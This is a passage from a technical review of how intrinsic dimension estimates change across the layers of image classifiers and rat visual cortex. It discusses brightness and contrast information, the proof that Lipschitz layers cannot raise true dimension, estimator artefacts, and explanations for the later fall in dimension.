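| Brightness | Average pixel value | None, falls from the first layer | – |
| Contrast | Average output of an edge-detecting filter | Third convolutional layer | Falls sharply |
| Orientation | Angle at which the patch's gratings have the most power | Fifth convolutional layer | Falls sharply |
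| Corner | The two strongest orientations | Fifth convolutional layer | Falls more slowly and levels off in the middle layers |

The untrained network showed none of these peaks. In the deeper layers, the trained network's units carried even less information about contrast and orientation than the untrained network's. The trends were much the same after the ReLU and in other VGG networks.

Training affects brightness information mostly in the first layer. The kernels learned there sum to nearly zero, as they must to cancel brightness, which confirms one step of the hypothesis in a network trained on real photographs.

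The untrained copy also loses brightness information, but gradually. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to later kernels having more weights, which brings the average weight closer to zero. This explanation is probably incomplete, because a kernel's response to a uniform increase in brightness depends on the sum of its weights, and the sum of random weights typically gets further from zero as their number grows. Another likely reason is that larger patches vary more internally, and random weights respond to that variation as well as to brightness.

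Receptive fields grow from 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer to 24 by 24 in the fifth and 196 by 196 in the last convolutional layer. The quantity plotted in each curve therefore changes with depth. Brightness, for example, is measured over a tiny spot in the first layer and over most of the image in the last. The untrained copy has the same receptive fields, so the difference between the two networks is more informative than the trained curve alone.

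Muratore and colleagues also measured information about the image's category. It stayed low for about half the network's depth, increased over the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones. Their 1,500 images probably include only one or two from most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which is very few for this measure. But a separate test supports the late increase. Linear classifiers trained on 250 images from each of 10 categories, using the activations of up to 250 units, improved over the same layers.

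### Networks trained only up to a chosen layer

The fall in information might come from the architecture, for example the growing receptive fields. To test this, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks that kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and used random weights in all later layers. If the architecture alone causes the fall, information should decline in the random layers just as it does in the trained ones.

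With the first 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 layers trained, contrast information instead grew through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. This is probably because higher contrast makes activations larger overall after a ReLU, so random sums of them also vary with contrast. The fall in contrast information in the fully trained network must therefore come from what its later layers have learned. Brightness information was also consistently lower in the fully trained network than in hybrids with one, two or three trained layers.

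When only the first five layers were trained, orientation information still dropped steeply from the sixth layer onwards, though not as far as in the fully trained network. So the architecture causes part of the loss, and training causes the rest. The results for corners were similar but noisier.

The hybrids are good evidence that training makes single units less informative about low-level features. Muratore and colleagues did not report the dimension of the hybrids, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly. If the loss of contrast information drives the rise in dimension, dimension should rise less in hybrids that keep this information.

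### Why single units are not enough

Information can disappear from every individual unit and still be present in the layer. Suppose two units have activations $b+3c$ and $b-3c$, where $b$ is brightness and $c$ is an unrelated quantity with the same Gaussian distribution. Each activation alone carries only 0.08 bits about brightness, but their sum is exactly $2b$.

Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing step can add information about the original input. Muratore and colleagues point out that this applies to a whole layer but not to their measure, the average over single units, so contrast information per unit can increase over the first three layers.

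TwoNN estimates dimension from the distances between points, which depend on all the units together. Rotating the cloud of activations changes how much information each unit carries but leaves every distance, and so the estimated dimension, unchanged. A fall in single-unit information is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in dimension. A more relevant measurement would be the share of the squared distance between images that comes from their differences in brightness or contrast.

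The timing is also a problem. Ansuini and colleagues found that the dimension peaks at roughly layers 3 to 6 of a 16-layer network. Contrast information grows until layer 3 and orientation information until layer 5, so both increase during much of the rise in dimension. Only brightness information falls throughout, and training removes most of it in the first layer. Removing brightness could still start the rise, as it probably does for the artificially brightened digits. But most of the contrast and orientation information disappears when the dimension is near its peak or already falling.

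### Brightness information in the rat's visual cortex

The rat recordings come from Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*. They recorded from 26 anaesthetised rats, in the primary visual cortex (V1) and three areas to the side of it (LM, LI and LL). The rats saw 10 objects in 380 conditions, which differed in position, size, rotation and brightness. Each condition appeared about 26 times on average. The data contain 771 units, each either a single neuron or a cluster of neurons that the electrodes could not separate.

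Tafazoli and colleagues divided the information in each unit's response $R$ about the stimulus $S$ into two parts:

$$I(R;S)=I(R;L)+I(R;S'\mid L).$$

Here $L$ is the amount of light falling on the unit's receptive field, and $S'$ is everything else that distinguishes the stimuli. The median total information fell from about 0.12 bits in V1 to about 0.06 bits in LL, and almost all of the loss was in the brightness term. Contrast information also fell from area to area.

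At the same time, objects became easier to tell apart despite changes in their appearance. A linear classifier using 96 units distinguished pairs of similarly bright objects with 76% accuracy in LL and about 66% in V1. Tafazoli and colleagues stress that such gains per neuron don't mean that a later area as a whole carries more information, because the later areas contain far fewer neurons.

### Dimension in the same recordings

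Muratore and colleagues averaged each unit's response over repeated presentations, which gave 380 points per area, and used TwoNN to estimate each area's intrinsic dimension. Because the areas had different numbers of units, they repeated the estimate on random subsets of units, fitted a power law and extrapolated to an unlimited number of units. V1 had the lowest estimate and LI the highest at every number of units they tried.

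| Area | Units | Surface relative to V1 | Share of information unrelated to brightness | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 228 | 100% | About 25% | Lowest |
| LM | 131 | 31% | About 25% | Intermediate |
| LI | 260 | 3.5% | About 25% | Highest |
| LL | 152 | 2.1% | About 50% | Intermediate |

The estimated dimensionality rises from V1 to LI and then falls in LL, but this fall is much smaller than the one in a network's last layers. Muratore and colleagues explain that LL is not the end of the pathway. They expect dimensionality as low as that of a network's final layers to appear in regions for memory and decisions instead.

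Four points are weak evidence for a rise and fall, since a random ordering would show one a quarter of the time (6 of the 24 possible orders). The position of LM is also uncertain, because Tafazoli and colleagues did not find that it processes objects better than V1 does. Without LM, the highest of the three remaining points would be in the middle by chance one time in three.

The loss of brightness information also does not match the estimated dimension well. The share of information unrelated to brightness hardly changes from V1 to LI, while the dimension rises. That share then doubles from LI to LL, while the dimension falls. Contrast fits the hypothesis better, because the share of information unrelated to contrast grows significantly from V1 to LI.

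Noise could exaggerate the rise in dimensionality. Firing rates declined along the areas, and weaker responses are usually noisier relative to their size. This noise raises TwoNN estimates. Averaging over repeats only partly removes it, and extrapolating to more neurons doesn't help because each neuron adds its own noise. Tafazoli and colleagues checked their information results on units with matched firing rates, and the dimension estimates need the same check. Noise alone would not explain the fall to LL, where the responses carried the least information.

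Anaesthesia adds another uncertainty because, as Tafazoli and colleagues acknowledge, it can depress activity, especially in higher areas. However, it allowed them to repeat the stimuli many times and excluded the effects of attention and learning.

It is also difficult to match the rat areas to particular layers. Muratore and colleagues roughly equate the four areas with layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16, arguing that the retina and thalamus correspond to the earliest layers. This would explain why contrast information rises at first in the network but not in the rat. But the network's dimension is already near its peak or falling in layers 5 to 8, while the rat's is still rising from V1 to LI. In mice, *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization of Mouse Visual Cortex* (2019) also matched all the visual areas to layers near the middle of VGG-16. V1 matched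 a somewhat earlier layer than the other areas, which had no clear order.

Each layer of VGG-16 receives input only from the layer before it, whereas the rat's visual areas also have connections that skip stages. V1 sends signals directly to LI and LL, and LL also receives input from the thalamus.

### Other measurements in the cortex

The clearest conflicting result comes from macaques. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) computed the participation ratio of the responses to each object. In a trained ResNet-50, it rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones. In the macaque pathway, it fell from a V1-like stage to the intermediate area V4, then rose in the inferotemporal cortex, the highest stage they examined. The V1-like stage is a weaker basis for comparison than the recordings from V4 and the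 inferotemporal cortex. The participation ratio is also a linear measure, so it could change differently from TwoNN. But the study used the same measure for the network and the brain, which makes its comparison more direct than the one with rats.

Results from mice also differ from the rat profile. *Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy* reports lower dimensions in LM and some neighbouring areas than in V1, whereas the rat estimate rises from V1 to LM. The mouse study measures the dimension of each object's responses separately, while the rat estimate combines all ten objects. A reviewer noted that the paper did not explain how it calculated dimension, so noise might have affected the result. In *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex*, a classifier distinguishing textures from scrambled versions needed two to four principal components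 in LM and four to twelve in V1. These counts include only the directions useful for that task, not all those in which the responses vary.

In humans, *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* found low dimensionality in early visual areas and higher dimensionality in later visual and frontoparietal regions. It counted the dimensions needed to reproduce the differences between brain-scan responses to 33 images. Noisier signals in the higher regions could also produce this increase. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* instead found a similar power-law spectrum of variances in several visual regions, which gives no sign of a rise and fall.

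TwoNN can be unstable on neural recordings. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) applied it to responses from about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1. Two recordings from the same mouse, each with 2,800 natural images, gave estimates of about 55 and 30. With only 32 images, the estimate was about 13. The paper's own estimator, which fits the distribution of distances within neighbourhoods of many sizes, gave 215 and 189 for the two large recordings. The rat profile compares four areas recorded partly in different animals, so variation like that between the two mouse recordings could change the order of the areas.

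## Whether the measured rise can be a rise in true dimension

The measured rise cannot be a rise in true dimension. A convolutional layer can stretch, fold or discard parts of the cloud of activations, but it cannot increase the number of coordinates needed to describe it. Schulte and Rügamer proved this for almost every kind of layer in common use. Their proof concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, whereas every published profile is estimated from a finite sample, so the estimate can rise while the true dimension stays the same or falls.

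### Layers as Lipschitz maps

A function $f$ is a Lipschitz map if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor $L$:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The usual parts of an image classifier all have this property:

| Step | Largest factor by which it can stretch a distance |
|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected layer | The largest singular value of its weight matrix |
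| ReLU | 1 |
| Max-pooling over separate blocks | 1 |
| Batch normalization at inference | The largest learned scale divided by its stored standard deviation |
| Shortcut in a ResNet | 1 plus the factor of the layers it bypasses |

The edge-detecting kernel with 8 in the centre and −1 elsewhere, for example, can stretch a distance at most 16-fold, because 16 is the sum of its absolute weights. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so the factor for a whole network can be enormous, but it is always finite.

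The proof requires each layer to be a fixed Lipschitz function of its input. Batch normalization in training mode does not qualify, because an image's activations then depend on the other images in the batch. Adding random noise to the activations can add dimensions. Discontinuous steps, such as rounding or keeping only the $k$ largest activations, are not Lipschitz.

In a ResNet, a block's output depends on the layers inside the block and, through the shortcut, on the block's input. True dimension can therefore rise from a narrow layer inside a block to the end of that block. But Ansuini and colleagues measured only at the ends of blocks, and true dimension cannot rise from one block's end to the next.

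### Why such a map cannot raise the dimension

The true dimension at a point is the exponent $d$ for which the share of data in a small ball of radius $r$ around the point scales as $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data before a layer and $\nu$ the distribution after it. The argument has four steps.

1. Draw a ball of radius $\rho$ around a point $x$. After the layer, everything in that ball lies within $L\rho$ of the new point $y=f(x)$.
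2. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $y$ therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball did: $\nu(B(y,L\rho))\ge\mu(B(x,\rho))$.
3. Take logarithms and divide both sides by $\log(L\rho)$. For a small ball this number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\log\nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\le\frac{\log\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

4. Let $\rho$ shrink to zero. Then $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity while $\log L$ stays fixed, so $\log L$ stops mattering. The left side becomes the dimension at $y$ and the right side the dimension at $x$.

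The dimension at $y$ is therefore no higher than at $x$. The same argument applies to every layer, so the true dimension never increases from one layer to the next.

Some continuous functions do raise dimension. A space-filling curve, for example, maps a line segment onto a square. It must stretch small distances by a factor that grows without limit as they shrink, moving points $\varepsilon$ apart to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart. Schulte and Rügamer also prove a bound for functions of this kind, which in this example allows the dimension to double at most. None of the steps in the table stretches distances without limit.

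The result also holds if each category of images has its own manifold, because the four steps use only a small ball around one point and so apply to each manifold separately. Under another standard definition, the Hausdorff dimension, a union of manifolds has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member, and this dimension cannot rise either. Measuring one category at a time therefore does not remove the conflict with the measured rise.

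Schulte and Rügamer argue that a photograph's file only approximates a continuous range of images, so a positive dimension still makes sense for photographs. If the images were just the files, the theorem would be trivial, because there are finitely many possible files and any finite set has dimension zero. They accept this conclusion for language models, since prompts consist of separate symbols and can all be listed. The true dimension of a language model's activations is then zero in every layer.

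They conclude that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the true dimensions. This is justified for the rise, because the true dimensions cannot rise through the layers as the estimates do. It goes too far for the later fall, because true dimension can fall and the estimates may be tracking it. The theorem is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

They also suggest, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that the estimate should not increase through a Lipschitz network. They acknowledge that passing this test would not show that an estimator is accurate; a program that always returned 7 would pass.

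### How an estimate can rise anyway

The effect of $\log L$ vanishes only as $\rho$ approaches zero. Suppose the share of data within radius $\rho$ is $\rho^d$, and a layer can stretch distances tenfold. At $\rho=0.01$, the right side of the inequality is $2d$, so the quotient on the left could be twice the true dimension. At $\rho=0.000001$, it could still be 20% too high. With a few hundred images in a high-dimensional cloud, neighbours are much farther apart than this.

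A layer can also raise the estimate by undoing the kind of stretching that Cagnetta and colleagues describe. Take a 1-by-1 square and stretch it into a strip 10,000 long and 1 wide. If 500 points lie at random on the strip, each one's nearest neighbour is typically about 10 away along its length, and the width hardly affects the distances. TwoNN then gives a dimension of about one, although the strip is two-dimensional. It would take around a million points to bring the typical spacing down to a tenth of the width.

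A layer that divides the long coordinate by 10,000 turns the strip back into a square, and TwoNN then estimates its dimension as about two. The true dimension is two both before and after the layer. The layer never increases a distance, so its factor $L$ is 1. The digits with added random brightness probably behaved similarly, except that the network could also remove the brightness coordinate altogether.

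Cagnetta and colleagues found no rise in their own convolutional networks, which they trained on artificial data with no stretched direction. Dimensionality fell steadily because of how the networks learn the task, called the random hierarchy model. A program generates each input level by level, from a category label down to the smallest features, choosing at random among several equivalent groups of features at every level. A network that learns the task gives equivalent groups nearly the same activations, starting with the smallest features and moving up one level per layer, so the number of distinguishable inputs shrinks with depth.

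The steady fall is consistent with the stretching explanation, but it does not show an estimator tracking true dimension. The task in the dimension experiment had only 6,232 possible inputs, and a finite set of points has dimension zero, so its true dimension was zero from the start. The estimates described how the distance between neighbours shrank as the sample grew, which is also a finite-scale property.

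### Neighbour distances in language models and image classifiers

Schulte and Rügamer then investigated what changes the estimates. TwoNN and its relatives use ratios of neighbour distances, and the estimate rises as these ratios approach one. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11 away. The ratio is 1.1, so the local estimate is $1/\ln 1.1$, or about 10. If both distances grow by 40, the ratio drops to 1.02 and the estimate rises to about 50. If both distances grow fivefold, the ratio and the estimate stay the same.

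Most of the detailed evidence comes from three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, each given 10,000 passages. Schulte and Rügamer measured the distances to the first through 64th nearest neighbours at every layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the dimension estimates declined a little.

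Layer width was constant, so it could not have caused the measured rise. The average cosine similarity between passages, which measures how closely their activations point in the same direction, hardly changed with depth, staying near 0.2 in two of the models and 0.8 in the third. Of the possible causes compared, only the length of the activation vectors grew along with the neighbour distances. But length alone cannot explain the rise. Multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the ratios between neighbour distances unchanged, so the growth has to be uneven across directions.

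The evidence for convolutional networks, given in an appendix, is less complete. It covers AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, with 500 images from each of seven categories. The distances to the first five neighbours grew and shrank by similar amounts from layer to layer, and Schulte and Rügamer conclude that this explains the profile. But in these networks the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, probably because the layers get smaller, and the neighbour distances followed a similar curve. Subtracting the same amount from two distances moves their ratio away from one and lowers the estimate, so similar changes in distance can explain a rising estimate only in layers where the distances grow.

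This explanation is also partly circular. The TwoNN estimate is the reciprocal of the average logarithm of the distance ratio, so saying that the ratios approach one restates that the estimate rises. The cause of the rise has to be something other than the neighbour distances.

### The entropy of the covariance spectrum

The best candidate explanation for the measured rise is that the covariance eigenvalues become more even. For each layer, Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so an increase of 0.69 doubles the effective number of linear directions. In the language models and in all four convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell with the estimated dimension.

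This calculation doesn't use neighbour distances, so the agreement is informative. A plausible mechanism is that, as with whitening, more evenly spread variance makes the distances between points more equal. The theorem doesn't limit this, because a layer can make the eigenvalues more even without increasing the manifold's dimension. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading the profiles as describing how variance is distributed across linear directions, and reporting entropy alongside them.

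The plots give the two measures separate vertical axes, so their curves can look alike even if one changes proportionally much more than the other. With 500 images, the entropy also cannot exceed $\ln 499$, or about 6.2. Too few images therefore flatten the peak of the entropy curve, just as they flatten the peak of a nearest-neighbour estimate, and this may account for some of the resemblance.

The covariance spectrum probably explains much of the change between early layers, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the shape of the cloud matters too. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues obtained a far lower TwoNN estimate for the real activations than for Gaussian points with the same covariance. So two clouds can have the same entropy but very different nearest-neighbour estimates.

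### A one-dimensional curve that fills many directions

Bending can raise the linear dimensionality without changing the true dimension. The circle warped by extra cosine and sine coordinates is an example:

$$\gamma(t)=(\cos t,\sin t,\cos 2t,\sin 2t,\dots,\cos mt,\sin mt).$$

Its true dimension is one for every $m$, but if $t$ is uniformly distributed around the circle, its participation ratio is $2m$.

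The map from the ordinary circle ($m=1$) to this curve is Lipschitz, with

$$L=\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\dots+m^2}.$$

For $m=10$ this is about 19.6, so a map of the kind the theorem covers can raise the participation ratio from 2 to about 20 while the true dimension stays at one.

TwoNN gives the right answer when the points are close enough together. With 500 random points, neighbouring values of $t$ are about 0.013 apart on average. For $m=10$, the curve is nearly straight over that distance, and the estimate is about one. For $m=10{,}000$, the curve winds through many directions between neighbouring points, so most pairs of points are almost the same distance apart, about 141. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give a dimension of about 20. Strong bending can therefore raise both nearest-neighbour estimates and linear measures.

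Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, studied curves of this type with evenly spaced points, which occur in networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock). Each point has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so TwoNN is undefined. Adding a little noise produces an estimate, but it grows in inverse proportion to the noise over a thirtyfold range, without levelling off. The same test on a two-dimensional surface gave a stable value near two. In one trained network, TwoNN returned 68 for activations with 64 coordinates, although their dimension cannot exceed 64. The example shows that an estimate can come entirely from the scale of the measurement, although photographs are not evenly spaced in this way.

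### Generating features to separate categories

Recanatesi and colleagues interpret the rise as feature generation, in which early layers compute many new features from the pixels and later layers select the combinations useful for the task. They compare the first phase to kernel methods, older classifiers that map data into a space with more coordinates and separate the categories there with a flat boundary.

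More coordinates help because of a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Suppose $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, which means that they have no special alignment, and each point has one of two labels at random. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the labels is

$$P=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For 100 points, this is about $3\times10^{-18}$ in 10 dimensions, exactly ½ in 50, and 1 in 100 or more.

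If four points on a circle at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are coloured alternately red and blue, no straight line separates the colours. Adding the coordinate $\cos 2t$ separates them, since it is 1 at both red points and −1 at both blue ones. In general, a flat boundary can separate any two-colour labelling of up to $2m+1$ points on the curve, even though the curve remains one-dimensional.

The $d$ in Cover's theorem is thus a number of linear directions, which can rise through a Lipschitz network, so feature generation is compatible with the proof if "dimension" means the dimension of the space the features span. A weighted sum can spread the cloud more evenly across the linear directions it already occupies, but it cannot add new ones. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU can, because it bends the cloud. The average increase across the ReLU, a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19, is consistent with this, but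 also with no increase.

The evidence matches the theory only loosely. Recanatesi and colleagues used nearest-neighbour and graph-distance estimators, which are meant to ignore the bending that adds linear directions. The entropy curves from convolutional networks and the rise in participation ratio that Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky found in ResNet-50 support the theory more directly. Both groups that reported the profile in 2019 also measured one category at a time, whereas Cover's theorem is about separating categories. Spreading out the images within one category does not by itself separate them from images in other categories.

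Two further results suggest that the task's demands do not control the size of the rise. Convolutional layers tended to raise the estimate even before training, and training on 100 categories instead of ten did not significantly increase the estimate. Random features can also make categories easier to separate, so the untrained result does not refute the account that expansion helps separate them, but it does mean that an expansion is not evidence that the network has learned something useful.

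### Was the dimension always a matter of scale?

Researchers who use these estimators can reasonably reply to the proof that they never measured the limit at radius zero. Dimension at a finite scale can rise without contradicting the theorem. Doimo reviews many methods that look for an intermediate scale, large enough to avoid noise and small enough to avoid curvature. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) describes a separate scale analysis for every combination of model, text collection and layer.

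The reply is valid, but it means that the measured rise is a rise in dimension at a chosen scale, not in the number of coordinates needed to describe the images. The scale also differs between layers, because the estimate always uses the two nearest neighbours and each layer changes the distances between images. The profile therefore compares layers at different scales, each set by the spacing of the sample in that layer.

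### If the peak is a lower bound, the input estimate is too low

Another reply starts from the usual caution that high estimates are lower bounds. If this is right, the theorem can be turned round. Write $d$ for a true dimension and $\hat d$ for an estimate:

$$d_{\text{input}}\ge d_{\text{peak}}\ge\hat d_{\text{peak}}>\hat d_{\text{input}}.$$

The first inequality is the theorem, the second is the assumption about lower bounds, and the third is the measured rise. In the large ImageNet networks, the estimate is about 30 at the input and 100 to 120 at the peak. If the assumption holds, the photographs would have a true dimension of at least 100, and the estimate at the input would be too low. The same reasoning applies to every layer before the peak. Replacing each estimate with the highest one at that layer or later would give a curve that is flat up to the peak and falls afterwards.

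Measurements on pixels support this. Huang and colleagues gave all the images of one ImageNet butterfly the same average brightness and contrast, which raised their Profiled estimate from 58.8 to 104.0. The koala photographs showed a similar increase. As long as no image is almost uniform, this adjustment is a Lipschitz map, so it cannot have raised the true dimension. The estimate for the original pixels was probably too low because differences in brightness and contrast hid finer variation.

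The effect was much smaller in low-resolution photographs. For CIFAR-10 birds, the Profiled estimate stayed at 34.0, and for cats it rose only from 32.8 to 35.4. Estimates still rise in the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, so brightness and contrast cannot be the only reason the estimate is low at the input.

This reply fails if noise pushes the peak estimate above the dimension of interest. Huang and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on artificial data. When they randomly displaced the points by 40% of the usual distance to the tenth neighbour, every version overestimated the dimension on average, by 9% to 33%. Photographs contain camera grain and compression artefacts, and edge-detecting kernels amplify such fine detail. The grain could therefore have little effect on the distances between raw images but a large effect a few layers later.

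Whether this matters depends on what counts as the data. If the data include the grain, and it varies independently in each of an image's 150,528 colour values, the photographs have that many true dimensions, and the lower bound holds but is of no interest. If the data are the scenes without the grain, an estimate of 110 at the peak does not show that they have at least 110 dimensions. One test would be to add a known amount of grain to the images. If this changes the estimate at the peak much more than the estimate at the input, noise probably causes part of the rise.

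The lower bound can fail even without noise. The tightly wound curve has a true dimension of one but an estimate of about 20, and large differences in overall activation can also push a distance-based estimate too high. The theorem proves that the estimates at the input and the peak cannot both be accurate, but it does not show which one is wrong, and both may be.

### The wording that survives

It is defensible to say that, in samples of a few hundred images per category, the dimension estimated from neighbour distances rises over the early layers and then falls. During the rise, the distances from an image to its near neighbours become more nearly equal, and in the four networks tested the variance also spreads more evenly over linear directions. Huang and colleagues likewise accept the proof, report the same rise and fall in their own profiles, and treat the curves as evidence about the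 geometry of the activations and the behaviour of the estimators.

The claim that early layers increase the intrinsic dimension of the data, or add dimensions to the data manifold, is not defensible. The term "dimensionality expansion" is acceptable if it refers to linear directions and comes with a linear measurement, such as the participation ratio corrected for the number of images.

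## Explaining the fall and its link to accuracy

True dimension can only fall or stay the same through a network. A layer lowers it by giving the same activations to images that differ in some independent way. This makes sense for a classifier, because two photographs of koalas in different poses need the same label. It is less clear how training causes this, or whether networks that discard more of these differences classify images better.

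### Noise in the output weights

Recanatesi and colleagues trace the fall to random fluctuations in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, so each adjustment differs slightly from the one the full training set would give. They analyse the effect in a network with one hidden layer. Let $h$ be the hidden activations for an image, $w_{ij}$ the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$, and $y_i$ the target, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all outputs and images.

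To simplify the analysis, they replaced the real fluctuations with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every output weight. If $e_i=y_i-\sum_j w_{ij}h_j$ is the error without noise, the squared error with noise is

$$\Big(e_i-\sigma\sum_j\xi_{ij}h_j\Big)^2,$$

where the $\xi_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In the average over the noise, all the cross terms vanish, which leaves

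$$e_i^2+\sigma^2\sum_j h_j^2.$$

The noise thus adds a cost proportional to the squared length of the hidden activations. Adding this up over the images $\mu$ gives

$$L(\sigma)=L(0)+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C),\qquad C=\sum_\mu h^\mu (h^\mu)^{\top}.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is the total squared activation. Unlike the covariance matrix, $C$ is not centred. Summing over $c$ outputs multiplies the penalty by $c$, but this constant does not affect the argument.

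Suppose a layer has two hidden units and a single output that adds them. The activations (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give an output of 4, but their squared lengths are 10 and 8. They differ along the direction (1, −1), which has no effect on the output. Variation in that direction adds to the penalty on squared length without reducing the error, so the total loss is lowest without it. The same holds for every direction perpendicular to all the rows of the output weight matrix $W$. A hidden layer of 200 units that feeds 10 outputs would therefore keep at most 10 linear directions.

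If the hidden activations could take any values at all, the best choice would be

$$h^{*}=(W^{\top}W+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}W^{\top}y.$$

If the first layer's representation depended on the image only through its label $y$, all the images of a category would map to one point, and the class manifold would have dimension zero. A real first layer usually cannot achieve this for a large training set. Recanatesi and colleagues show that, without a ReLU, the best first-layer weights still remove every direction that does not affect the output.

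### What the two-layer model leaves out

The penalty depends on the size of the activations and not directly on their dimension. Halving every hidden activation cuts $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ to a quarter without changing any measure of dimension, and doubling the output weights then restores the original output. The derivation rules this out by treating the output weights as fixed. In practice, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages it.

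With a ReLU, hidden activations cannot be negative, but $h^{*}$ may have negative entries. When it does, the network must keep some activity in directions that don't affect the output, so the dimension stays higher than in the linear case. Real training noise is also correlated between weights, whereas the model's noise is independent.

Recanatesi and colleagues tested the prediction on their seven-layer fully connected network, which classified Fashion-MNIST images. Except in the first layer, the initial weights passed activations on unchanged, so any later difference between layers came from training. When they added noise with $\sigma=0.005$ to all the connections during training, the estimated dimension fell more steeply with depth. Smaller batches, which make the weight updates noisier, also made the fall steeper.

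These results support the predicted direction of the effect. But the dimension also fell without added noise, and the experiment does not show how much of that fall came from the ordinary noise of training. The experiment also did not use a convolutional network.

Doimo reports that if the last hidden layer of a convolutional network is wide enough, its units split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. This happened only in regularized networks that classified every training image correctly. Extra copies of a unit widen the layer without increasing the number of coordinates needed to describe the images, which may be why doubling the width of a network barely changed its estimated dimension.

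### When categories separate in ResNet-152

The fall might also come from images of the same category gathering together. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) found the 30 nearest neighbours of each of 90,000 ImageNet photographs at each layer of ResNet-152. They then calculated how many of those neighbours were also neighbours at other layers and how many belonged to the photograph's own category.

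In pixel space, the images formed two large clusters, one mostly light and the other mostly dark. By layer 34, where the estimated dimension peaks, these clusters had disappeared and images had lost nearly all their original neighbours. The clusters disappeared over the same layers in which the estimate rose, which somewhat supports the idea that early layers raise the estimate by removing differences in brightness.

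Neighbourhoods then changed slowly, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours. At layer 142, only 10% of neighbours came from the image's own category, compared with 0.3% by chance. This share jumped to 72% over the few remaining layers. Doimo and colleagues compare the jump to nucleation, in which small ordered regions suddenly appear in a liquid as it begins to freeze. Broader groups, such as insects, birds and ships, formed before individual categories did. Other ResNets and VGG networks showed the same late jump.

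Category neighbourhoods form too late to explain most of the fall in dimensionality. In the large ImageNet networks, the estimated dimensionality starts to fall less than 40% of the way through the network, while category neighbourhoods in ResNet-152 form in the last tenth. Most of the published profiles also use images from one category at a time, so the estimate falls even when there are no other categories to separate.

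The two changes can also occur independently. Doimo and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on handwritten digits shrunk and moved to random positions. The share of neighbours showing the same digit rose with depth, but the estimated dimension stayed almost constant. For the middle layers, a more promising explanation seems to be the gradual merging of equivalent features, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues found in their artificial task. It is still uncertain whether this also happens with photographs.

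The neighbour counts also cast doubt on the peak dimensionality estimate. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others, or 84% of the sample. Hubs like this were mostly simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a plain background. When so many images share the same neighbours, their distance ratios are far from independent, so removing the hubs could change how far the estimate falls.

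### Class manifolds and flat boundaries

The output layer of a classifier separates categories with flat boundaries, and a lower dimension may make this easier. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured how many categories a layer can separate this way. Suppose someone assigns each category at random to one of two groups. The layer's capacity is the largest number of categories per unit for which a flat boundary can very probably separate all the images in one group from all the images in the other.

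If each category is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each consists of $M$ unrelated points, it is $2/M$. If each fills a flat, unbounded space of $D$ dimensions, it is

$$\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

By this last formula, a layer of 4,096 units could separate about 51 categories of dimension 80, or about 200 of dimension 20. Real class manifolds have a limited extent, so the number of separable categories also depends on their size.

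Cohen and colleagues measured both properties using anchor points, the points that determine where the best boundary lies. Each manifold contributes at most one anchor point for a given grouping, and that point changes with the grouping. The "manifold dimension" is the number of directions in which a manifold's anchor points spread, and the radius is their total spread relative to the distance between categories.

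For the highest-scoring 10% of images in each category, the manifold dimension in AlexNet fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from 1.4 to 0.8. The geometry improved very little in an untrained copy of the network. When Cohen and colleagues kept the trained network but assigned images to categories at random, the geometry stayed the same from layer to layer. The fall therefore depends on both training and real categories.

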